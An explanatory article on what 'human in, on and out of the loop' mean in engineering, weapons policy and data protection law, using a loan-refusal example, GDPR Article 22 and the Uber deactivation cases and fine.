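# Humans in, on and out of the loop in the law and policy of automated decisions

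## What the three phrases mean and where they come from

Human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop describe three positions people can have when software makes or helps make a decision. A human in the loop has to act before the decision can take effect. A human on the loop supervises a system that decides by default, and can stop or change what it does. When humans are out of the loop, nobody approves, supervises or can change the individual decision; some writers say "off the loop" instead. Engineers first used these terms for machines that people steer. Military planners and their critics later applied them to weapons, and lawyers now use them for decisions about benefits, jobs, credit and policing.

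### One loan application, three arrangements

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of $8,000. Her form and credit record give the bank its input data: her income, existing debts, missed payments and time in her current job. Software turns these into a score from 0 to 1,000, which is meant to track how likely she is to repay. She gets 580. The bank has set a threshold of 620, and the software bases its recommendation on which side of the threshold an applicant falls, so it recommends refusing her. The decision is a further step, in which the bank turns her down. Recommendation and decision can be days apart or the same event, and the three arrangements differ mainly in what happens between them.

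With a human in the loop, the recommendation goes to a loan officer, and the applicant hears nothing until the officer presses "approve" or "refuse". If the officer is off sick, the application waits. The officer can also override a recommendation to refuse the loan because of something the score leaves out, such as the applicant's recent move to a better-paid job.

With a human on the loop, the software sends the refusal itself. A supervisor can see the day's refusals on a screen and hold or reverse any of them, but has to notice the case first. The refusals go out even if the supervisor is off sick.

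Without the screen and the button, humans are out of the loop. Staff may still look at monthly totals, but nobody looks at her case or could change it.

Unlike an override, which the bank's own staff initiate, an appeal starts when the applicant asks the bank to reconsider, usually after the refusal has taken effect. A bank could offer appeals under any of the three arrangements. Whether an appeal puts a human in the loop is open to argument. The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price write in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a system "arguably" has a human in the loop if a person can review the automated decision before anyone carries it out. On that reading, an appeal would qualify if the bank held the refusal for two weeks while the applicant objected, but not if the refusal took effect immediately.

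The software is identical in all three versions of the story, so "out of the loop" does not mean "very advanced", though people sometimes use it that way. Crootof and colleagues warn against confusing the two. They give the example of a car that can drive itself in all conditions but may still have a human in the loop if the law gives its owner a reason to take the wheel. Conversely, a crude rule in a spreadsheet can refuse people with nobody watching.

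### From control engineering to the battlefield

The loop was originally a feedback circuit. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. The loop is "closed" because each result becomes the next input. A person can do the comparing and correcting instead, as a pilot does when holding a heading. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a review of the years 1940 to 1985 by an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, dates the first models of such a person to the 1940s. Tustin in Britain, and James, Nichols and Phillips in the United States, described the operators of tanks and aircraft with the same kinds of equations that engineers already used for machines. Later models could predict an operator's response with 95% accuracy, though only for well-defined tasks such as steering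 and tracking. In 1965 McRuer and colleagues reported that operators adapt to whatever they are controlling, so that person and machine together behave in much the same way even when the machine changes. They concluded that the two should be modelled together.

In the same year M. J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, split control systems roughly into "closed-loop systems without a human in the loop" and systems that contained one. There was not yet a category for a human "on" the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), in which a US Army lawyer argues for dropping the phrase, begins the phrase's history with Pedelty's review.

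The third position grew out of what engineers call supervisory control. The supervisor sets goals and limits, typically as if-then rules, and a machine carries out the task with its own sensors and motors and reports back, much as a subordinate would to a manager. Sheridan describes six stages in the development of this arrangement. The operator first does the task by hand, then works through displays and controls, then gets a computer that improves the display and runs fixed sequences. At the fourth stage, the computer closes the loop by itself for short periods. At the fifth, it may be far from the operator, and at the sixth, one person supervises several machines at once and has to divide their attention among them. In today's terms, the operator moves from in the loop to on the loop around stage four.

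Pilots and the people who study them still use the words more strictly than lawyers do. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024), an article in an aviation safety magazine, defines being in the loop as having direct control of the machine, like the driver of a manual car in stop-and-go traffic. A loan officer who clicks "refuse" on one application after another would hardly meet that definition. Automation researchers also use "out-of-the-loop" performance problem to describe a state of mind in which operators lose track of what is going on when they turn from active participants into passive recipients of information. Someone can therefore hold the required position, with the required controls, and still be out of the loop in this older sense.

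*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the current phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, people's responses become material for further training. One loan officer could do all three jobs in a morning by catching a mistake, giving the bank's consent, and leaving a record of overrides that the vendor uses to retrain the model. A demand for "a human in the loop" does not specify which of these jobs the person is there to do.

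The three-part scheme now familiar in law came from military usage. In its plan for unmanned aircraft up to 2047, the United States Air Force (2009) equated supervisory control with "man on the loop" and predicted that people would increasingly move there from "in the loop". The loop in this case was the cycle in which a combatant observes, orients, decides and acts, rather than the thermostat's loop. The Air Force expected technology to cut this cycle to micro- or nanoseconds, so a person who had to approve each pass would be by far the slowest part. People would instead monitor the execution of decisions and keep the power to override the system, or change its level of autonomy, during a mission. The Air Force added that political and military leaders had to resolve the legal and ethical questions before they authorised machines to make lethal decisions.

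### *Losing Humanity* and the Pentagon's directive

Three years later the phrases reached a much wider public through *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It called for a ban on weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, and used the phrases to identify those weapons. Two days after the report's release in November, the US Department of Defense issued its first public policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The directive also has three categories but does not use the loop phrases for them.

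| Position | Human Rights Watch | Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Robots that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command | "Semi-autonomous": once activated, meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected |
| On the loop | Robots that can select targets and deliver force while a human operator oversees them and can override their actions | "Human-supervised autonomous": the design lets operators intervene and end an engagement before damage reaches unacceptable levels |
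| Out of the loop | Robots that can select targets and deliver force without any human input or interaction | "Autonomous": once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator |

The rows match closely enough that Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) sets the two vocabularies side by side. They differ on the middle row. The Department counts a supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon because it classifies weapons by whether a human or the weapon selects the target, and a supervised weapon selects its own even when a human is watching.

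Human Rights Watch instead divided the on-the-loop category. It wanted to ban any "fully autonomous weapon", a term it applied to all out-of-the-loop weapons and to on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that they are "effectively out-of-the-loop". It could quote Major Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but had written that human oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

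If 4,000 refusals a day scroll past the bank's one supervisor, the arrangement is still supervised under the Department's definition, which depends on what the design lets an operator do. Under the campaigners' definition it may well be out of the loop, because that depends on how much supervising goes on. The same disagreement recurs in nearly every civilian law on automated decisions, and the campaigners' approach is harder to administer because somebody has to find out what the supervisor does all day. The concern persists in military debates, where Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) adds its own recommendations to a call on states to keep life-and-death decisions from becoming "de facto automated".

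The top row includes some "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch. The Department counted them as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker finds only targets a person has chosen. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, accordingly lists such missiles under "human in the loop". The person acts once, when selecting the target, and the category doesn't require that anyone be able to call the missile back. A person "in" the loop may therefore have less control over the last few seconds of an attack than a person "on" it.

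The Department's standard for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which does not mention a loop, is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch welcomed the directive as recognising a basic requirement that a human be "in the loop" for lethal force, but objected that nobody could tell what "appropriate" meant. It was unclear, for example, whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would be enough. The US government later answered, in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the right level varies with the weapon and the setting. The Department last revised the directive in January 2023. Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the meaning of "autonomous weapons" is still in dispute.

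### Into welfare, credit, hiring and policing

The phrases spread from one field to another because the same question arises in each. Whether the software is used by a missile battery, a benefits office looking for overpayments or a police force matching faces, it singles somebody out, that person may be harmed as a result, and people want to know who has to approve the action first. Legal scholars at first worked on this field by field, with separate literatures on weapons, medicine and benefits. In 2017 Meg Leta Jones wrote about the European Union's use of the human in the loop as a regulatory tool. In 2023 Crootof and colleagues, citing a survey by Ben Green, reported that more than forty government policies require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions.

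In their hiring example, an employer's software scans each CV for certain terms and each video interview for traits such as willingness to work hard, then rejects whoever falls short. If no human reviews or oversees the process, humans are off the loop. If someone can step into an individual case to change or approve the result, a human is in the loop. This definition deliberately merges "in" and "on", because lawmakers tend to focus on whichever individual is involved in a particular decision, whether that person approves it or watches over it.

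They also do not require the human to be effective, although some of them had insisted on "meaningful" involvement in earlier work. They dropped that requirement because they wanted to study how the law places people in these systems without making sure that they can do the job, and a definition that excluded ineffective humans would have left out those cases. Under their definition, a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen is in the loop, whereas the campaigners of 2012 would not have counted such a supervisor.

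Appeals became far more important when the phrases moved from weapons to civilian decisions. They have no real place in the military scheme because a missile strike cannot be undone, whereas a bank can reconsider a loan. Civilian law can therefore give someone the right to have a person review a decision afterwards, even if no human was involved in making it.

Most statutes don't use the loop phrases. Under the EU's data protection regulation of 2016, the test is whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing, which lawyers shorten to "solely automated". The EU's AI Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems. Elsewhere the usual term is "human review", which can come before a decision takes effect or long after it. None of these terms corresponds exactly to in, on or out of the loop. The loop phrases appear more often in speeches and policy papers. For example, a White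 House framework of 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

Legislators may have been wise to choose other words, because the label depends on where one draws the loop. DiNapoli shows this with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including the choice to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. Similarly, a loop drawn around the single loan refusal may contain no human, while one drawn around all the bank's lending includes the managers who set the threshold at 620.

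The three phrases raise two questions. The first is which legal duties fall on the bank, and which rights the applicant gains, when a person moves from one position to another. The second is what the phrases obscure, since people chose the data and set the threshold in every version of her refusal, including the one with nobody in the loop.

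## How to tell the three positions apart

A law can attach duties to the three positions only if there is a way to tell which one a person holds. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a test of cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person can prevent, change or override a decision, or alter the process itself. Baum and Laux do not define "out of the loop" separately, but it covers anyone who meets neither description.

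### Gates and switches

A person in the loop has been compared to a gate, which every decision must pass through, and a person on the loop to a switch, which can divert a decision that would otherwise go ahead. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If a loan application waits while the bank's loan officer is off sick, the officer is a gate. If the bank then adds a rule that the software refuses any application an officer hasn't dealt with within five days, the officer becomes a switch, because a decision now goes out either way, even though the officer reads the same files and presses the same buttons as before. The crew of a fire-and-forget missile are also a gate, because nothing launches without them.

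A supervisor who watches closely and never intervenes is harder to place. For Baum and Laux, it depends on whether the decision needed the supervisor's endorsement. If the bank cannot release the day's refusals until the supervisor has signed the list, the supervisor is in the loop, however little thought goes into signing. If the refusals go out without a signature, the supervisor is on the loop, and watching makes no difference to those refusals. Baum and Laux still see value in such watching, because a good supervisor would have stopped a defective refusal if there had been one.

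When a supervisor on the loop intervenes in a decision, they become necessary to its result, just as a loan officer in the loop would be. You therefore can't tell from a file marked "refused by J. Smith" which position Smith held. You also need to know what would have happened to the other files if Smith had been absent. The process needs a person in the loop for every decision, but it needs a supervisor on the loop only for the decisions they change.

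### Supervision during, after and before a decision

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop supervision by when the person can act. Synchronous supervision, typically by someone watching a screen, takes place while the decision can still be stopped. It need not be fast. If a bank holds its refusals for a week so that a supervisor can look through them before they take effect, the supervision is still synchronous.

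In asynchronous supervision, the supervisor reads logs or audits results afterwards, then changes how the system handles later cases. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of an arrangement of this kind at a German university, where eight tutors reviewed 159 statistics students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The reviews came too late to help a student who had already received a bad explanation. They could improve only later conversations, and they had little chance to, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback first and the model was updated with it only once. The tutors never became sure that their comments mattered, and under the causal test they had reason to doubt it, given how little their comments could change the assistant.

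In anticipatory supervision, a person sets limits before the system acts. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too quickly for anyone to step in. Someone who can adjust the braking's sensitivity still has influence over it. Since any design choice limits what a machine does later, they also require that the person set limits for a live process in a particular setting, and be able to see how it behaves and revise those limits. A choice that nobody can revisit while the system is in use is simply design. The driver of the same car may be in the loop for lane changes, which need confirmation, and on the loop for the route, which the car picks unless the driver overrides it.

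The asynchronous and anticipatory forms stretch the category a long way, because neither lets anyone change an individual decision. When the bank's staff looked only at monthly totals, humans were out of the loop in the refused woman's case. If they could also move the threshold, Baum and Laux would place them on the loop of the bank's lending process. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the first shows whether anyone could have changed her result.

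Appeals don't fit this scheme neatly. If the bank delays the refusal while the applicant objects, the reviewer is a synchronous supervisor. If the refusal has already taken effect, the reviewer can still reverse it, whereas an asynchronous supervisor can affect only later cases. It is probably clearer to treat an appeal at that stage as a second decision, with the reviewer as its gate.

### What the ten-step scale passes over

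Decades earlier, in 1978, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank had published a more detailed scheme with ten levels of automation, running from human control to a computer that ignores the human. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7, it acts and then informs the human. At level 8 it informs the human only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 not at all.

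Baum and Laux argue that the move from 5 to 6, though only one step among several on this scale, is a change of kind, because a gate, which holds each decision until a human approves it, becomes a switch, which a human must use to stop it. Suppose 100 recommended approvals are waiting when the loan officer goes home on Friday afternoon. At level 5, all 100 applicants are still waiting on Monday. At level 6, with a 24-hour veto period, the bank has made 100 loans that nobody looked at. Overwork has much the same effect as absence. At a gate it produces a queue, which tempts the officer to approve cases without proper review, while at a switch it produces no visible sign of trouble. The step from 6 to 7 arguably matters just as much to the person affected, since after it nobody can stop the decision in time.

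Miller (2005) had already drawn this distinction in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It separated "override" authority, under which a subordinate carries on unless the supervisor intervenes, from "approval" authority, under which the subordinate cannot proceed until the supervisor agrees. Miller also noted that Sheridan's levels describe how much authority a machine has but give little detail about the task it has authority over. For example, no single level describes a mission in which an operator sends a drone to photograph a target, insists on approving the take-off, leaves the flight entirely to the software, and accepts only recommendations about the photograph.

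Others have objected to using a single scale. Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and recommends designs that are high on both, whereas the ten-step scale implies that more of one means less of the other. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, reject the idea of a loop for most decision systems, because a control loop returns to its starting point and a loan refusal does not normally get sent back to the employers and lenders whose records went into it. They also observe that levels of automation usually differ in whether the machine or the human contributes first, and in whether the machine acts unless halted or waits for an instruction. Baum and Laux's test covers only the second difference.

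### The person as part of a computation

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) ask how much a person's answer can change the result. They borrow from the theory of computation the idea of an oracle machine, a program that can pause, put a question to something outside itself (the "oracle"), and continue with the answer. The oracle's answers need not be right, and the programmer need not know how it reaches them, so it is a reasonable model of a human decision-maker such as a loan officer.

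Their test is whether the program asks a "real query", meaning one where different answers can lead to at least two different final outputs. The human may also press an emergency stop, but stopping the program without any output does not count as one of the two. This gives them three kinds of human involvement, each matching a known kind of computation:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the program asks no real queries. It has its own answer for every input (a "total function"), and the human can only stop it from delivering that answer.
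- **Endpoint action:** the program does its part, asks one real query, and returns the human's answer as the result. Computer scientists call this a "many-one reduction", because the program has turned the whole problem into a single question.
- **Involved interaction:** the program asks a real query, works on the answer, asks another, and so on, with no number of questions fixed in advance. This is a "Turing reduction", after the mathematician Alan Turing.

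Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner as their example. If it offers a driver one route to take or leave, the driver is a trivial monitor. If it offers a choice between the fastest route and the most economical, the driver's choice is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver might type "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner would ask when, then what the driver needs to bring, and might suggest the train. They rank a fixed list of ten questions below a full involved interaction, despite the number of questions, because it is close to one long question in ten parts.

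They favour involved interaction because it gives people more chances to catch errors and lets them see the intermediate steps. However, it also makes it harder to work out whose contribution caused a failure. They derive the benefits from the structure of the computation rather than from trials with people, and they concede that a designer could meet the formal test with pointless questions, such as asking the human what 1 + 1 is.

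The two schemes can classify the same person differently. Suppose a loan officer must sign each loan approval and can only sign or halt the process. For Baum and Laux, the officer is in the loop because no loan goes out unsigned. For Chiodo and colleagues, this is trivial monitoring because they do not count a halt as an outcome, so the program has only one possible output. Ignoring halts makes sense for a program, but a halt still leaves the applicant without a loan. If the officer's "no" sends out a refusal, there are two outputs and the signature becomes an endpoint action.

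Being classified as on the loop or as a monitor under these schemes doesn't guarantee that a person can act in time. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Its operator could brake or take the wheel. Chiodo and colleagues class the case as trivial monitoring, and by Baum and Laux's test the operator was on the loop. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the operator, who had been looking down, got the first warning only 0.2 seconds before it.

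### A lender with three branches

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100. Its software immediately refuses anyone who scores under 40. It sends applications that score from 40 to 70 to a loan officer, who approves or refuses them. It approves anyone who scores above 70 but holds the approval until the next morning, and until then a supervisor can change it to a refusal.

| Score | If no person acts | Each branch as its own process | The whole system as one process |
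|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | The refusal goes out | Humans out of the loop | Supervisor on the loop |
| 40 to 70 | The application waits | Officer in the loop | Supervisor on the loop; officer fits neither definition |
| Above 70 | The approval goes out | Supervisor on the loop | Supervisor on the loop |

Each branch is easy to label. Nobody can stop the refusal of an applicant who scores 35. An applicant who scores 55 waits for the officer, who is a gate. An applicant who scores 85 gets the loan unless the supervisor uses the switch, and this supervision is synchronous because the veto comes before the approval takes effect. Chiodo and colleagues' scheme would place both the officer and the supervisor under endpoint action, since either can produce an approval or a refusal.

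If we treat everything the lender does to decide an application as a single process, the officer is no longer in the loop, because the process decides all applications under 40 and above 70 without the officer. The officer is not on the loop either, since that would require every application to get a decision by default, and those in the middle band get none if the officer is absent. We can say only that the officer is necessary for the outcomes in the middle band.

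The supervisor, by contrast, is now on the loop of the whole process. Because the officer now counts as part of that process, every application gets a decision by default, and Baum and Laux's definition then requires only that the supervisor be able to intervene somewhere. The power to veto the decision on an application that scored 85 is enough. The applicant who scored 35 therefore counts as having gone through a process with a human on the loop, although that human has no power over refusals and only the boundary of the process has changed.

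Suppose 1,000 people apply each month and 300 of them score under 40. The lender can truthfully say that a human supervises its lending process, and a critic can truthfully say that it refuses 300 people a month without anyone being able to intervene. If the decision is defined more narrowly as the score itself, nobody is in the loop even for the middle band, because the software produces the score of 55 before the officer sees it. A manager who reviews the results and can move the cut-off of 40 is an anticipatory supervisor of all the refusals below it.

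Baum and Laux accept that whether a human counts as in, on or out of the loop depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Their test cannot determine where those boundaries should be, but courts have to decide this before they can apply a rule about automated decisions. An applicant who wants to know whether a person could have changed the result can learn more from the branch their case followed than from the process as a whole.

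### A necessary person who thinks through the machine

Two people can hold the same causal position but reach their views in very different ways. For example, two officers might handle cases in the lender's middle band. One gets the score along with the applicant's payslips, bank statements and explanation of a missed payment. The other gets the score, an amber label and a summary written by the software. Neither applicant gets a decision until the officer acts, so both officers are gates. But if the software has misread a payslip, only the first officer can notice.

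Baum and Laux treat this as a separate dimension, asking whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgment without the system. If so, they call the human and machine "complementary"; if not, they call the combination "hybrid intelligence". Either can occur in or on the loop. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the facts of the case is in the loop and complementary, and so is the officer with the payslips. A surgeon who sees hidden tissue through an augmented-reality display is in the loop and hybrid, because the surgeon could not make the same judgments without the display. Someone who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on camera and steps in on their own assessment is on the loop and complementary. Baum and Laux's example of a hybrid on the loop is an intensive-care doctor who supervises an early-warning system and has, over time, come to judge danger in terms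 of the system's models. Even when overriding the system, this doctor draws on ways of thinking learned from it.

This kind of dependence can be useful, as when the surgeon's display shows what the surgeon could not otherwise see. It becomes a problem when the person is there to check the machine, because a check needs some independent basis for disagreement. Baum and Laux say the distinction is a matter of degree, and their test is generous because it requires only that the person could "in principle" form an independent judgment. An officer who has the payslips but never opens them would pass. The order of events, which Wilson and colleagues list among the things a designer can choose, may matter too. If the lender makes the officer record a view before revealing the score, the officer is still the same gate, but has first formed a judgment without the score's influence.

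For these reasons Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight", the EU AI Act's term, for a person on the loop who is prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Being a gate does not by itself make someone an overseer. A loan officer can hold both roles, but is then checking a process that they also help to run. Where a lender has nobody else to check each case, Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, or designing the software to show the officer where their judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

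## How much human involvement European and British law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, divides decisions into two categories: those "based solely on automated processing", and all others. It doesn't distinguish between a person who must approve each decision and one who can step in to stop it. A bank that leaves a loan refusal entirely to software needs a specific legal ground and must give the applicant extra rights. If a loan officer took part in the refusal, Article 22 doesn't apply, so its reach depends on what counts as taking part. Britain kept the article when it left the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026 with rules that make full automation easier to justify.

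### Article 22 step by step

Suppose the bank that refused the woman her loan is in the EU. Article 22 protects her only if there was a decision, the decision rested solely on automated processing, and it affected her seriously enough.

The refusal is clearly a decision. It is harder to say whether her score of 580 was already one. The EU's Court of Justice took up that question in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023.

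If software sends an applicant a refusal by itself, the processing is solely automated, even if she typed in her own income and people wrote the software. Decisions can be solely automated without the software building a profile of anyone, as when a camera system sends out speeding fines with nobody looking at them.

The decision's effect on the person has to be legal or "similarly significant". A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or status, for example by ending a contract or denying housing benefit. The examples of similarly significant effects in the GDPR's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Under guidelines issued in 2018 by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced, it also matters how long the effects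 last and whether they exclude people. Most targeted advertising does not have a similarly significant effect, though under the guidelines it may if advertisers keep showing high-interest loans to people in financial trouble.

Her refusal meets all three conditions, so the bank needs one of three grounds:

- **Contract:** the automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her.
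- **Law:** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards, as some laws against tax evasion do.
- **Consent:** she has explicitly agreed to it.

A bank that relies on contract or consent to automate a decision must let an applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Even when the automation is lawful, a person must therefore intervene if she asks, although this usually happens after the refusal. The bank must also tell her that it automates such decisions, and give her meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin. The bank can base a solely automated decision on such data only with her explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs safeguards in either case.

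Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a ban or a right to object, because it gives people a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions. If it were only a right to object, a bank could automate every loan refusal until an applicant objected. The Working Party read it as a general prohibition, and the Court of Justice agreed in SCHUFA.

### The French law of 1978 and the directive of 1995

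The rule dates back to 1970s France, before the software it now governs existed. In 1974 newspaper readers learned of a government plan, called SAFARI, to link official files on every citizen through a single number. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978, which set a stricter rule for courts than for other bodies. A court decision that involved assessing a person's behaviour could not be based on an automated profile of that person, even if the judge added their own reasoning. The law prohibited administrative and private decisions, such as those of a benefits office or a bank, only if such a profile was their *sole* basis. The word "solely" thus began as a concession to organisations that wanted to keep using computers, and the stricter rule for courts is still part of French law.

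Article 15 of the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The directive let a company automate a contract decision without further safeguards if the customer got what they had asked for, such as approval of an application.

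In its notes to a 1992 draft, the European Commission explained that the output of sophisticated software looks objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. However, the rule this concern was meant to justify covers only decisions in which no person takes part.

The GDPR kept the rule's limit to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate personal aspects, added explicit consent as a ground for such decisions, and set minimum safeguards. It also allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

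### Two clerks or eighty-three officers

Suppose the bank refuses 4,000 people a day and a clerk confirms each refusal. If the clerk's confirmation counts as human involvement, the bank needs none of the three grounds and owes none of the Article 22 safeguards. A bank that only wants to avoid Article 22 will then hire two clerks, who can confirm the day's refusals in about 11 hours at ten seconds each. Loan officers who spent ten minutes on each applicant's payslips and bank statements would take 667 hours, so the bank would need about 83 of them working eight-hour days.

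The woman would then be worse off than if the bank had used no clerk. Article 22 lets her insist that a person look at her case when software alone refuses her, but not when a clerk clicks "confirm" and the click counts as human involvement, even though nobody has thought about her application in either case.

The Working Party's guidelines say that organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, which the GDPR calls controllers, cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. If someone routinely applies a machine's output without really influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also say that controllers should record how much people are involved and at what stage.

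This test differs from the distinction between humans in, on and out of the loop. A clerk who signs every refusal without reading it is in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, but the guidelines would treat the refusals as solely automated. A supervisor on the loop who never opened this woman's file had the authority to help her but did not consider her case. Her refusal is probably solely automated as well, even if the supervisor read and reversed a dozen others that day.

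A bank can document a reviewer's authority with a job description and their competence with a training record, but it is much harder to prove that the reviewer actually considered each case. If an officer agrees with the software in 100 cases out of 100, the software may be very good, or the officer may have stopped reading the files. In draft guidance of March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it, according to the trade publication PPC Land. An inspector would still have to work out which cases the reviewer should have overruled.

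### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal

The best-known case in which a court applied the test was decided on 4 April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several claims by drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after accusing them of fraud. The drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached those decisions, and whether they were entitled to know depended partly on whether the decisions were solely automated.

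Uber argued that people had made the decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. Its software flagged suspicious patterns, but specialists on a risk team in Kraków investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this argument in 2021. The Court of Appeal disagreed and found that the human involvement was not much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not given the drivers a hearing or made clear what qualifications or knowledge the Kraków staff had. The court concluded that there was too little evidence of actual human intervention.

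Uber said that every deactivation had to pass two checks, but it lost because it did not prove that its staff in Kraków had read the cases. The court did not find that they had clicked through cases unread. A company with the same procedure might well have won if it had records of who reviewed each case, what they looked at and how the driver replied.

The Ola case concerned decisions less serious than dismissal. The District Court held in 2021 that Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' earnings were solely automated decisions with significant effects. On appeal, Ola also had to explain how it used "earnings profiles" and "fraud probability scores" when it allocated rides. A driver whom the software ranks low loses a little income on each allocation, many times a day.

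### The €825 million fine

The AP's own case against Uber began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The AP led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led the AP to fine Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States.

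On 21 August 2026 the AP announced a third fine, of €824,990,000. In the Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling dates the decision to 17 August and ranks the fine as the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, a little under half of the legal maximum.

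The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber was fined for taking fully automated decisions about drivers and for not telling them enough about this. The case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. Uber temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when its systems flagged suspected fraud, such as needless detours or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. It also temporarily deactivated drivers whose customer ratings fell too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports the Dutch authority's finding that all three kinds of decision involved a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

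Uber disputes the finding and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It added that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber also says it ended the practices years ago, according to *Uber fined €825M* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+. The AP agrees that the violations have stopped.

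Uber and the AP directly contradict each other only on whether a person took part in permanent deactivations for low ratings. On fraud, Uber says that a person reviewed every permanent deactivation, while the AP's finding covers only temporary ones. Uber's main argument about temporary suspensions is that they were short, which bears on whether their effect was significant. The regulators answer that a driver with a blocked account cannot earn.

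Divided among 126 drivers, the total would be about €6.5 million each, but that count covers only one of the five years and excludes all temporary suspensions. The opportunity to dispute a suspension also does not show that a person took part in the original decision. A driver who wins an appeal may already have lost several days' income because software alone suspended the account.

The fine is less informative about rubber-stamping than the Amsterdam judgments, because the AP found no human involvement to assess, whereas the Amsterdam judges considered whether the people in Kraków did enough. If Uber shows on appeal that staff did take part in the ratings cases, the judges will need to apply the test of authority, competence and consideration to what those staff did.

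Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that the courts had not yet made a final decision. The amount may well change. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

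Uber's failure to inform drivers mattered in its own right, because people cannot ask for human intervention in a decision they don't know was automated. In a survey the AP published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that the law entitles them to ask for it.

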